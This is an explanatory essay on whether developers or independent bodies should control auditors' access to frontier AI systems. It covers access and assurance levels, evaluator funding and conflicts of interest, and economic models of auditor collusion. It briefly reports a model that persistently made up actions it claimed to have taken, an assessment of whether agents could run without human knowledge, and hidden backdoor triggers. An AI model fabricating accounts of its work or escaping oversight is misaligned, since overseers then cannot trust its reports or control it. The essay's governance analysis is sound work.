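# Who should control auditors' access to AI systems: the developer or an independent body?

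## What is third-party access to an AI system, and who can grant it?

Third-party access to an AI system is the permission and practical means for an outside organisation to use a developer's models, read its records and code, and talk to its staff. This organisation, the auditor, checks whether the developer's safety claims are true. The people who rely on the auditor's findings, called report users, may be regulators, company boards, insurers, customers or the general public.

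Most of the argument about access concerns frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier system as one whose performance is no more than a year behind the best in existence, and a frontier developer as a company that trains such systems from scratch or substantially extends what they can do. A firm that only builds a product on someone else's model falls outside the definition.

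Frontier developers describe their own testing publicly, usually in a "system card" released with a new model. Readers often cannot tell the exact conditions of a test or whether the company left out an unwelcome result. Some details, such as how a model might help someone build a chemical weapon, should stay secret, so developers should not publish everything. An auditor can instead examine the confidential material and tell the public what it shows.

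### Testing a model and auditing a company

A model test checks what one system does, such as whether it can write working code for a cyberattack or refuses when a user asks for help with a poison. An audit of a company also checks whether the company does what it says. Auditors look at whether staff followed the release checklist, who can overrule the safety team, and how well the company guards its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could run without the developer's safeguards). Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do both, and to judge the company against its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

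Their reason is that a test's results can be correct for the system examined but not for the company as a whole, which they call an abstraction error. An auditor may clear the flagship product without examining an internal research model that has wider permissions. The developer may loosen a filter or add a tool the week after the test, so users get a different system from the one the auditor tested. Or the company may protect its public interface well but store the model weights with poor security.

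The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, takes a narrower view, and its report on third-party assessments explicitly excludes broader auditing. The report lists three uses for outsiders: confirming the developer's own evaluations, testing the model by different methods, and providing expertise or labour that the developer lacks. The last is closer to contracting than to scrutiny, as the Forum more or less concedes. The difference in scope matters because a model test can be done with little more than a connection to the model, whereas a company audit requires access to documents and people.

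### What an auditor can establish at each level of access

The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI. Black-box access lets the auditor send queries and read the answers. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's internals and train it further, and grey-box access covers the range of partial access between the two. The paper coined the term "outside-the-box access" for access to everything around the model, including training data, code, documentation and internal test results. When the paper was written, outside audits of leading systems had relied on queries and a little documentation, as far as the public record showed.

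An auditor who can only query a model can prove that a failure exists, for example by finding one prompt that draws out instructions for making a nerve agent. But the auditor cannot prove that no such prompt exists, because there are far too many possible inputs to test. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

Model internals help with that gap. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to its user's politics. By querying the model, the auditor can only collect conversations in which it does not seem to pander. With access to internals, the auditor can try to train a classifier to predict from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, whether the user has said they are conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, that is better evidence that the model will not pander on this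 point, though another classifier might succeed. Casper and colleagues admit that such methods are imperfect, but they point out that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the internals of an open model, then applied them to the closed models. An auditor still cannot learn from activations why the company decided to release the model.

Training records and code can reveal where a problem came from. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Records also show what the developer found in its own tests and what it did next. But documentation describes the intended design, and the system in operation may differ, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges.

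Staff interviews can help reveal that difference. If a policy says the safety team must approve each release, an interviewer can ask whether the team has ever refused and, if so, what happened. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors speak to executives, to the people who run particular processes, and informally to other employees. Interviews cannot measure a model's capabilities, and the people interviewed may be mistaken or guarded.

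The 2024 argument was that queries are too little for a rigorous audit, and that a weak audit can do harm by creating unearned trust. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published the same year, defends black-box access as the necessary minimum, on the grounds that it shows how the system would behave in practice, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two positions are compatible, since a necessary minimum can still be too little for a rigorous audit. Queries also have a practical advantage, because once a product is on sale, an auditor can query it as any customer can. Somebody has to grant any deeper access, and any access before release.

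Developers understandably worry that granting access could lead to leaks. To reduce that risk, Casper and colleagues propose remote interfaces that let an auditor run analyses without copying the weights, secure rooms on the developer's premises, and confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors. They suspect that developers also resist deep access because it may expose poor performance or careless risk management, which could harm the company's reputation and legal position. An auditor who is refused access on security grounds may be unable to tell which motive is behind the refusal.

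### Two scales from January 2026

Two papers from January 2026 tried to turn this vocabulary into scales. The first, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), builds on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice. The paper treats access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed as separate dimensions, then combines them into Access Levels.

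- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information and at least 20 business days. It is more generous than it sounds, since the evaluator also gets a version of the model without its trained refusals, sees its reasoning traces and can switch the safety filters off.
- AL2 adds further training on the evaluator's own data, the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and a detailed account of how the developer ran its internal tests.
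- AL3 opens the internals fully, along with complete internal reports and a breakdown of the training data, for more than 20 business days.

More of one element of access does not make up for a lack of another. A backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is very hard to find by querying the model, even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset. Extensive documentation is of little use to an evaluator with five days to read it, and such short evaluation periods were common. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues judged AL2 to be feasible for developers to provide. They knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, though they relied on public information and could have missed private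 arrangements. Their scale measures how much access an evaluator has but leaves the choice of level largely to the company.

The second scale measures how far a report user can trust the result. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can detect | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several model versions, reasoning traces, some documents on one system | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Practice that departs from the documents; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
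| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of internals, extensive safety documentation, interviews across departments | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full view of internals, authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
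| AAL-4, very high | Continuous presence; several independently selected teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has foreseen |

They regard AAL-1 as the highest level of auditing practice at the time and cite as one of its first examples a review by METR, an evaluation non-profit, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000–$600,000, an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year, but they call these figures very uncertain. They consider AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible with the methods available at the time.

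The levels in the upper half of the table differ from the lower ones in who is in charge as well as in how much the auditor sees. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted report. AAL-4 probably requires government involvement. An auditor whom the developer can turn away at will is therefore limited to around AAL-2, unless the developer binds itself in advance not to refuse.

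All these definitions call for some caution because none comes from a neutral source. Contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI systems and stand to gain from wider access. Apollo staff also co-wrote the 2024 paper. The Frontier Model Forum represents the companies that would have to grant wider access.

### Two routes and five powers

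An auditor can get access to an AI system in two ways. The first is developer-mediated access, which the audited developer grants, scopes and can withdraw. This was the norm at the start of 2026. Brundage and colleagues describe one-off confidential contracts under which developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Under the Frontier Model Forum's approach, developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and developers judge which times and depths those are. Later in 2026, developers pledged to host embedded evaluators, auditors who work inside the company for weeks or months. This access is also developer-mediated as long as the pledges remain voluntary.

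Independently granted access comes from a law, a regulator or some other body, so the developer cannot refuse it at will. Statutory audit duties are the obvious example. Nuclear inspection is an older model. According to Casper and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Their right to enter nuclear facilities comes from agreements with states, not from the goodwill of plant operators.

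Few real arrangements follow a single route, because control over an audit consists of five powers that different parties can hold: choosing the auditor, paying it, setting the scope, opening the systems, and approving what the auditor publishes. When the UK's AI Security Institute tests a model before release, the government employs and pays the testers, and the developer decides whether to let them in. Under the EU code, a public text sets expectations about access and time, but the company that signed it still opens the systems and is the first to judge what is "appropriate". In financial auditing, US law requires listed companies to submit to an audit, and a public board writes the standards and inspects the auditors, but the company pays for the audit.

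Opening the systems is the hardest of the five powers to take away from the developer entirely, because its engineers have to create the accounts, explain the logs and keep the tools running, whatever the law says. If an independent body grants access, the developer loses the right to refuse, but the auditor still depends on its cooperation. The powers also depend on one another. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should hold an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors do. That works only if the auditor is free to publish the refusal, so a developer that controls publication can weaken the penalty for refusing access.

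### Principals, agents and the gatekeeper

Economists call someone who relies on another person to do a job the principal, and the person who does the job the agent. The agent knows more about the job and may want something different. For example, a car owner is a principal and her mechanic is an agent. When the mechanic reports that the brakes are fine, she cannot easily check, so she might ask a second mechanic to look. But suppose the first garage keeps the car, picks and pays the second mechanic, and lets him see only the front wheels. Even if his report is honest, she would be unwise to rely on it when deciding whether to drive the car.

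In an AI audit, the people who use the report are in the owner's position. They depend on one agent, the developer, to build safely, and on a second agent, the auditor, to tell them whether the developer has done so.

Foreign aid has a similar structure. In both cases, a funder pays, an intermediary passes on the money or access, and a recipient is meant to receive it. In an aid programme, the funder might be a donor government, the intermediary a health ministry in the country receiving aid, and the recipients the patients of a rural clinic. In an audit, the funder may be the developer itself, a philanthropy, a government or a shared fund. The developer is the intermediary, which mainly has to pass on access, and the auditor is the recipient.

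The comparison is inexact. Aid is meant to end up with patients, whereas an auditor has to turn its access into findings for the people who use its report, which adds a step. The larger difference is that an auditor may not notice when something is withheld. If a ministry keeps part of the money, the clinic runs short of medicine and will usually notice. The developer controls access to the evidence about itself, and the records it withholds may be the ones that would have shown the auditor that something was missing.

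## How do the interests of funders, developers and auditors diverge?

Developers have good reasons to invite an auditor in. An auditor can build confidence in their safety claims, as the Frontier Model Forum hopes, or find a fault before release, while it is still easy to fix. To find faults, a developer needs a private report that is as blunt as possible, but to reassure the public, it needs a favourable report from an auditor that outsiders believe would also have published an unfavourable one.

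Developers also want secrecy, and they have some reason to worry about leaks. In August 2026 METR disclosed on its *Updates* page that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its computer systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a developer deciding whether to share an unreleased model would have to weigh the risk of a breach. Developers want to avoid delay too, because a rival may launch first. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

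The developer knows which models it runs internally, what its own tests found and which incidents its staff have reported. It can mislead an auditor without lying, by choosing which records to show or leaving too little time to read them. Its own people may disagree about how much to show. An engineer may want an auditor to see a problem while an executive wants to launch on time, and the executive usually controls the auditor's access. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC (2026) reported that two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account.

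### What auditors want, and what only they know

Auditors generally say they want to find and publish the truth, and there is little reason to doubt them. METR's president, Chris Painter, has called the organisation accountable to "the public and the public's well-being", according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* But an auditor must also pay salaries and protect its reputation, and it needs the developer to invite it back.

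Auditors have conflicting reasons to protect their reputations, because the people who use their reports value candour while developers value discretion. Donors may also rely partly on developers' opinions of an auditor. When Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems, appealed for money on the funding site Manifund, it listed endorsements from an OpenAI co-founder and an Anthropic researcher.

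Only the auditor knows how hard it tried, so if it reports that it could not get a model to help with a cyberattack, readers can't tell whether the model is safe or the auditor gave up after two days. The auditor also knows what it asked for and did not get, and which passages it cut from the report. Much of this stays private by design. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover the organisation's relationships with developers, its funding and its access to unreleased models. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use codenames. Few developers would share an unreleased model on looser terms. The same secrecy means that if an engagement collapses, the public may never learn that it began.

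### Funders, governments and report users

Philanthropies fund much of today's auditing, and the organisations they support treat this money as a safeguard. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it relies on philanthropic funding to stay independent. A donor usually has less reason than a developer to want a favourable result. But donors have views about which dangers matter, and they can influence what an auditor examines without changing its findings.

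The Audacious Project, a collaborative funding initiative, raised about $38 million for METR and the research organisation RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of it was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). An auditor with such a grant can report honestly on dangerous capabilities without ever examining whether a chatbot harms teenagers. Transluce, by contrast, planned to spend 15% of its new funding on testing model releases and on risks of acute public concern, including child safety. A donor may also own part of an AI company, and the auditor may not know how much this affects the donor's decision on whether to renew a grant.

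Governments want to protect their citizens, but they also want their own industry to stay ahead. CNBC reported that President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and was unwilling to slow an industry that was driving the economy and the stock market. A government with those priorities gains little from publicising a serious flaw in a leading domestic model, and more from publicising one in a foreign rival's. It can also classify a finding. Sometimes that is right, because the finding would help an attacker, but outsiders can't judge whether secrecy was justified.

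Report users want a verdict they can rely on. An insurer knows its potential losses and a customer knows how it plans to use the model, but usually neither can repeat the audit, so they have to judge it by the auditor's name, its funding and how the report reads. Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, told NPR that transparency in the field is "quite poor overall right now". Report users also have their own biases. A company board eager to approve a launch may accept a short favourable summary without asking what the auditor was unable to see.

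### How auditors are funded

METR runs mainly on donations and lists the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK government's AI Security Institute among its supporters. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers, or donations made at their direction. METR used to be less strict about employee donations. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that METR was open to donations from developers' employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

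On 14 August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CNBC compared this with the $13.6 million in total contributions that METR reported in its tax filing for 2024. METR has grown fast, but the comparison probably exaggerates how fast, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. The $17 million announced for METR in October 2024 was more than all the contributions it reported for that year.

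Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay fair market value, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It wants evaluation to grow into an established industry in which evaluators earn fair pay.

When Transluce appealed for donations, it earned about 20% of its funding and hoped to build that revenue into a sustainable business. More than 25 organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had used its software for analysing AI agents, so some of the companies whose models it might examine also use its product. Transluce told donors that their money would let it put the public interest first "even when commercial incentives diverge".

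Vals AI is a for-profit company that tests how well models perform professional tasks, a narrower job than checking safety claims. In August 2026 it raised $40 million at a $400 million valuation in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation*. Part of the investors' case, according to *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), is that models increasingly ace public tests, which can leak into training data. Another investor, 8VC, writes in *Announcing Our Investment in Vals* that developers use Vals to see where their models stand, and that its results are a core part of the documents published with new models. Vals therefore has investors who expect growth, and that growth depends partly on staying useful to the companies it scores.

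### Why an unpaid auditor still depends on the developer

In *Assessing AI* (2025), the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, judges independence by asking, for example, whether the developer controls which systems an assessor examines, what questions the assessor may ask and how much of the findings become public. Its examples don't include payment, and an auditor who accepts no fee could still fail on all three points.

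Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that even an unpaid auditor who publishes an unfavourable report must wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

Suppose an auditor expects future fees worth F from a developer and values its future access at A. If publishing an unwelcome finding raises the chance of losing both by p, the auditor's expected loss from publishing is about p × (F + A). Banning fees would reduce that loss to p × A, but A may be larger than F for an auditor whose research depends on seeing unreleased models. Donations may not solve the problem either, since some donors probably support an auditor because developers give it access, and they could stop giving if it lost that access.

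METR faced this pressure in early 2026, when it assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it acknowledged that its need for strong relationships with companies had affected the exercise. It let companies withdraw without public notice and set a fairly high bar for objecting to their redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR stands by its conclusions. It takes no payment for these assessments, so fees cannot explain the concessions.

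An auditor that refuses developers' money may still accept other benefits from them. Developers give METR a large amount of free model use, which goes toward research and engineering as well as evaluations. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this free use and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers.

The list of assessments on METR's *Featured Research* page gives some idea of how important access is to METR. Of the 22 assessments dated between March 2023 and September 2026, METR marks 19 as partnerships with companies. The other three covered models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families, whose weights anyone can download, so METR did not need permission.

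Some auditors depend on developers much less. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, says in the comments on *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment* that it would be disappointing if developers cut off official relations with Redwood, but that this wouldn't threaten its existence.

Developers need auditors too, which should make them less likely to drop one over a bad report. One policy executive told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, and a company that dropped a respected one right after a bad report would attract attention. METR has also won better terms over time. Some of its earlier agreements required it to submit reports for a company's approval, but the companies in the 2026 exercise had no right to approve the public report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI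 researcher, nevertheless told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". The terms of METR's exercise partly support this, because a developer could leave without anyone knowing and so without harming its reputation.

Developers can offer auditors other rewards besides future access. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point to repeat contracts, shares in the company and later jobs there. They propose a pooled fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Anthropic is paying for its first embedded evaluators itself, but it also favours pooled or government money in the long term. With such a fund, assessors would no longer depend on developers for their fees, but they could still depend on them for access.

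### Shared funders and former colleagues

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman objects more broadly that many auditors are too close to the industry even when they take none of its money. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) responds to an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The letter called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", and Bak-Coleman asks whether the Forum's own members meet that standard.

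Bak-Coleman first traces how wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities that set up or support evaluation organisations. Many of these charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving to where it does the most good and has put large sums into AI safety. Staff also move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. The head of one member organisation, Guidelight, had previously advised OpenAI and worked for Longview Philanthropy, which also runs a fund that supports METR. A METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil companies and their investors had similar ties to the groups that checked on them. In his view, passing the money through a charity doesn't remove the connection between investors and evaluators.

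He has shown that the ties exist, but not that they changed any finding, and he says his map of them is incomplete. He says his concern is the structure and how the public will see it, whatever the individuals intend. He also dismisses the reply that some donors and former employees have given away or sold their shares. That seems too quick, because donors who no longer profit when an AI company does well have lost one reason to prefer good news about it.

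His argument is stronger when applied to the auditors as a group. If they learned their methods in the same places and answer to the same donors, they may overlook the same things. A second audit then adds less than it appears to, even if everyone involved is honest.

Previous employment is harder to interpret. In *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, Barnes told TIME that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and expected to argue for safety more effectively from outside. Someone like her knows where to look and may be less deferential than a stranger. There are also few alternatives to hiring people with past ties. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses safety-critical systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Business Standard reported that METR was struggling to hire enough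 researchers, and a ban on anyone with past ties would make hiring harder.

David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, also publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. His criticism is worth taking seriously, but his administration had its own reasons to resist stronger oversight.

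Such ties did not prevent criticism in at least one case. SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management, gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, who led a large investment round in Anthropic in 2021. SaferAI has nevertheless downgraded Anthropic three times, according to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Anthropic still ranks first among the companies rated. It may deserve that rank, but the ratings alone do not rule out a bias that keeps it too high even after the downgrades.

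### What conflict-of-interest policies can cure

Under METR's policy, as quoted by Bak-Coleman, staff record any potential conflict and how the person concerned contributed to the assessment, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details would trust the assessment materially less. METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest. Apollo bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation, and refuses work where the pay depends on the result. Apart from the contract itself, it accepts no grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

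These rules work well against specific, personal conflicts of interest. For example, if an evaluator owns shares in a developer, a colleague can take over. The ban on other grants is particularly sensible because a developer could otherwise reward a lenient report with a donation that had no visible connection to it.

Recusal does not help when the whole organisation has the conflict. METR can take one employee off a project, but it will still need to work with OpenAI next year. A colleague without a conflict is also not always available. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. NPR reported that METR's policy balances "required skills and potential bias", which implies that METR will sometimes accept a conflict to get the right expert.

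METR's test also depends on what a reasonable outsider would think, but METR itself decides what that is. Bak-Coleman, an outsider, applies the same test to the whole field and doubts that the field passes. An independent body could apply the test instead of METR. This would help with judgements about particular people but would not make the auditor any less dependent on access.

Transluce relies on its mix of income for protection, and there is some reason to think this works. When it tested OpenAI's o3 model before release, it reported that the model persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken. An organisation that earns a fifth of its funding can probably risk annoying a customer. If Transluce comes to rely mainly on earned revenue, publishing a finding like this will put more of its income at risk.

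### Producing facts and analysing evidence

Some audit tasks expose the auditor to these pressures more than others. Shlegeris distinguishes producing facts from analysing evidence. An auditor produces facts when it tests what a model can do or tries to break through a safeguard, and analyses evidence when it judges whether the known facts, whoever produced them, support a claim about risk. The two jobs require different skills, and Shlegeris finds it odd that proposals such as *Frontier AI Auditing* combine them. The table applies his distinction to four common tasks.

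| Task | Kind of work | What the auditor needs from the developer | Where the pressure falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model for dangerous abilities | Producing facts | Early access, enough time, a version without safety filters | Accepting a rushed or weakened test |
| Attacking internal monitoring or security | Producing facts | Permission to attack, and working knowledge of the systems | Stopping early; leaving weaknesses out of the public version |
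| Reviewing a developer's own risk report | Analysing evidence | The unredacted report and the records behind it | Accepting the developer's selection of facts; softening the wording |
| Rating companies from public information | Analysing evidence | Nothing | Guessing at what is secret; the preferences of the funder |

Independence matters most when nobody else can see how hard the auditor tried. For example, if an auditor attacks a monitoring system and finds few weaknesses, the developer has no immediate reason to complain that the attempt was weak. A poor analysis of published evidence is easier to expose, because any competent reader can check the same material.

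Readers lose that check when the evidence is private. Shlegeris uses the term "evidence-laundering", which he doesn't mean as an insult, for a report that gives a conclusion but withholds the facts behind it. He expects that outsiders should produce only a small share of the facts that matter to a risk assessment, and that companies will report most of them. Even an analyst with no financial ties could then be reasoning carefully from facts that the developer selected.

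The analyst also has to decide how to rate a company when information is missing. If it gives its best guess, a company with something to hide does better by staying silent. If it gives low ratings for silence, companies have more reason to disclose, but the ratings no longer describe the actual risk. Shlegeris recalls that AI Lab Watch, which rated developers from public evidence, initially marked Google down on security because the company had disclosed little. Some staff at Google DeepMind then thought the ratings less credible.

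## When does theory favour going through the developer?

The developer usually knows more about its systems than an auditor can learn in a few weeks, and it has the most to lose if the auditor finds a fault. An auditor who goes through the developer therefore gets better information but runs a greater risk that the developer will hide part of it. Economists have studied this trade-off since the early 1980s, mostly with factories, company accounts and salesmen in mind. Their models show how much hiding it would take to make an independent auditor the better choice, but not how often AI developers hide evidence.

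### Deals between the inspector and the inspected

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985; journal version 1986) adds a supervisor to the usual pair of principal and agent. The supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal, who can't see the work. In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the factory owner sees only that the parts arrive. An engineer checks a sample and reports how many were faulty.

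If the owner can see every payment among the three of them, he can pay the engineer the same wage whatever she reports, so that she has no reason to lie, and base the worker's pay on her count. But suppose the worker can reward the engineer secretly. He loses money for every faulty part she reports, so he will share some of what he saves with her if she keeps the count low. In this example her reports become worthless, and the owner would do better not to hire her.

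Tirole presents this as an extreme case. An owner who later learns something about the parts' true quality can tie the engineer's pay to it, which gives her a reason to be strict. In an AI audit, serious incidents after release might provide similar evidence, though some faults may take years to show up.

Tirole expects that the secret reward usually isn't money. He cites studies of French state organisations in which foremen mostly sided with their workers, so managers found it hard to learn what happened on the shop floor. He also argues that long relationships help people keep such deals, which may be why organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants between posts.

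*A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing* (Suzuki, 2011) gives a simple formal version. A capable manager can pretend that the job is harder than it is and keep an extra amount U at the shareholders' expense. An internal auditor finds proof of this with probability q. She can hide the proof but can't forge it. If the manager offers her a favour that costs him t, it is worth only kt to her, where k is between 0 and 1, because secret favours are awkward to arrange and lose value in the process.

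The manager would give up as much as U to keep the auditor quiet. She would value that at kU, so the shareholders must pay her at least kU for the proof. If q is the probability that she finds proof when the manager has something to hide, employing her saves the shareholders q(1 − k)U on average in those cases, before her basic wage. She is most useful when she is likely to find proof (high q) and the manager has no easy way to reward her (low k).

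Going through an AI developer probably raises both q and k. The auditor sees more, which raises q. But k also rises, because a developer that controls access can reward a lenient auditor by inviting it again, which is legal and needs no secret payment.

### Honest outsiders, penalties and second auditors

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) compares internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, with external auditors, who cost money but never collude. The best contract may then be to rely on the internal auditor and send in an external one at random. Suzuki adds that auditors often have good access to information inside a firm but come under pressure from the managers they audit. An outside organisation that audits an AI developer on the developer's terms is in much the same position as an internal auditor.

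The model assumes that the external auditor is honest. A real independent body may have its own reasons to soften a report, as a government does when it wants its national industry to stay ahead.

Kofman and Lawarrée find that auditors are useful only if the manager has a lot to lose. But a heavier penalty also increases the bribe he is willing to offer, so preventing collusion costs more. A law that imposed huge fines on developers after a bad audit could therefore make auditors less candid, unless auditors also had more to gain from honesty or more to lose from hiding a fault.

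The same economists later dropped the assumption that honest auditors are available. In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (1996), the principal sends two supervisors who might both take bribes. Suppose the agent gains 100 if both lie, so he can afford to offer each at most 50. If their reports differ, the principal punishes the liar by more than 50 and rewards the truthful supervisor with more than 50. Each supervisor then does better by telling the truth, whether or not the other lies.

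Two supervisors cost twice as much as one, so Kofman and Lawarrée ask whether the principal could send the second only some of the time. In their model, this works only if the principal sometimes tells the second supervisor that she is the second, and the agent doesn't know whether she has been told. A second supervisor who knows that the first took a bribe can earn a reward by exposing him, so she would demand a larger bribe than the agent can afford.

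The scheme also requires that the supervisors can't talk to each other, and it weakens if the same people meet repeatedly. Isolation and infrequent contact are both doubtful in AI audits, since there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations and many share donors and former colleagues.

Preventing all collusion between auditors and managers may not be worth the cost. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996), Kofman and Lawarrée consider a principal who can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. To stop the dishonest ones from taking bribes, he has to reward all auditors for refusing, including those who would have refused anyway. If he tolerates some collusion, he saves that money but deters managers less.

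All these deals concern what the auditor reports after finding something. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, also consider a deal made beforehand, in which the agent rewards the supervisor for not looking. They find that the principal can ignore this danger if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. That is hard to assume for AI audits, which can take months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. An auditor who stops early also leaves no finding for anyone to uncover later.

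### Letting the better-informed party decide

The developer's knowledge also matters before the audit starts, because someone has to decide what the auditor should examine and for how long. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, argues that a principal should hand a decision to a better-informed agent, rather than ask for advice and then decide, as long as the conflict of interest between them is not too large compared with the principal's own uncertainty.

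Suppose a regulator has to decide how long an audit should last. It thinks six weeks is about right, but its typical error is three. The developer knows the right length but always wants two weeks less. If large errors do disproportionate harm, we can measure the loss by the square of the error. The regulator's loss is then 3² = 9 if it decides alone and 2² = 4 if it lets the developer decide, so it should delegate. If the developer wanted four weeks less, the loss from delegating would be 4² = 16, and the regulator should decide for itself. By this measure, delegating is better than an uninformed decision whenever d < σ, where d is the gap between what the two want and σ is the regulator's typical error.

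Letting the developer decide how long an audit lasts can be better than asking it for a recommendation, even though the regulator knows the audit will be slightly too short. If the regulator asked for a recommendation and added two weeks to correct for this, the developer would expect the correction and recommend a still shorter audit. Once both sides adjust for each other, the regulator learns less from the recommendation.

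Dessein also finds that the principal usually does worse by keeping a veto, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. One reason is that an agent who fears a veto may propose what the principal will accept instead of what the agent's knowledge supports. Sometimes the principal does best by delegating to an intermediary. An experienced auditor might be a good intermediary if it understands the systems better than a regulator and wants a thorough audit more than the developer does.

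Theory supports giving the developer a say in technical choices, such as which version of a model to test first, because its aims in these choices probably differ little from the regulator's. It gives much less support to letting the developer decide whether to report an unfavourable finding, because their interests conflict most sharply on that decision.

### What a reader should make of silence

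A report user can draw conclusions from the fact that a developer withheld something, even without seeing what it was. Two economists worked out the basic argument in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. In *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds about his product is unfavourable.

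Suppose ten developers have models with safety scores from 1 to 10, one at each score. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. If all ten stay silent, readers assume an average score of 5.5, so developers with 6 or more publish to avoid being underestimated. Readers then know that the silent ones average 3, so those with 4 and 5 publish. The average among the rest falls to 2, so the developer with 3 publishes, and then the developer with 2 does too. Only the worst developer has no reason to publish, and readers can work out its score from its silence.

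This argument works only if disclosure costs nothing, developers can't lie, and readers know that the evidence exists. If it held for AI audits, it would matter little who controlled access, because developers with good results would show them and readers would assume the worst about the others.

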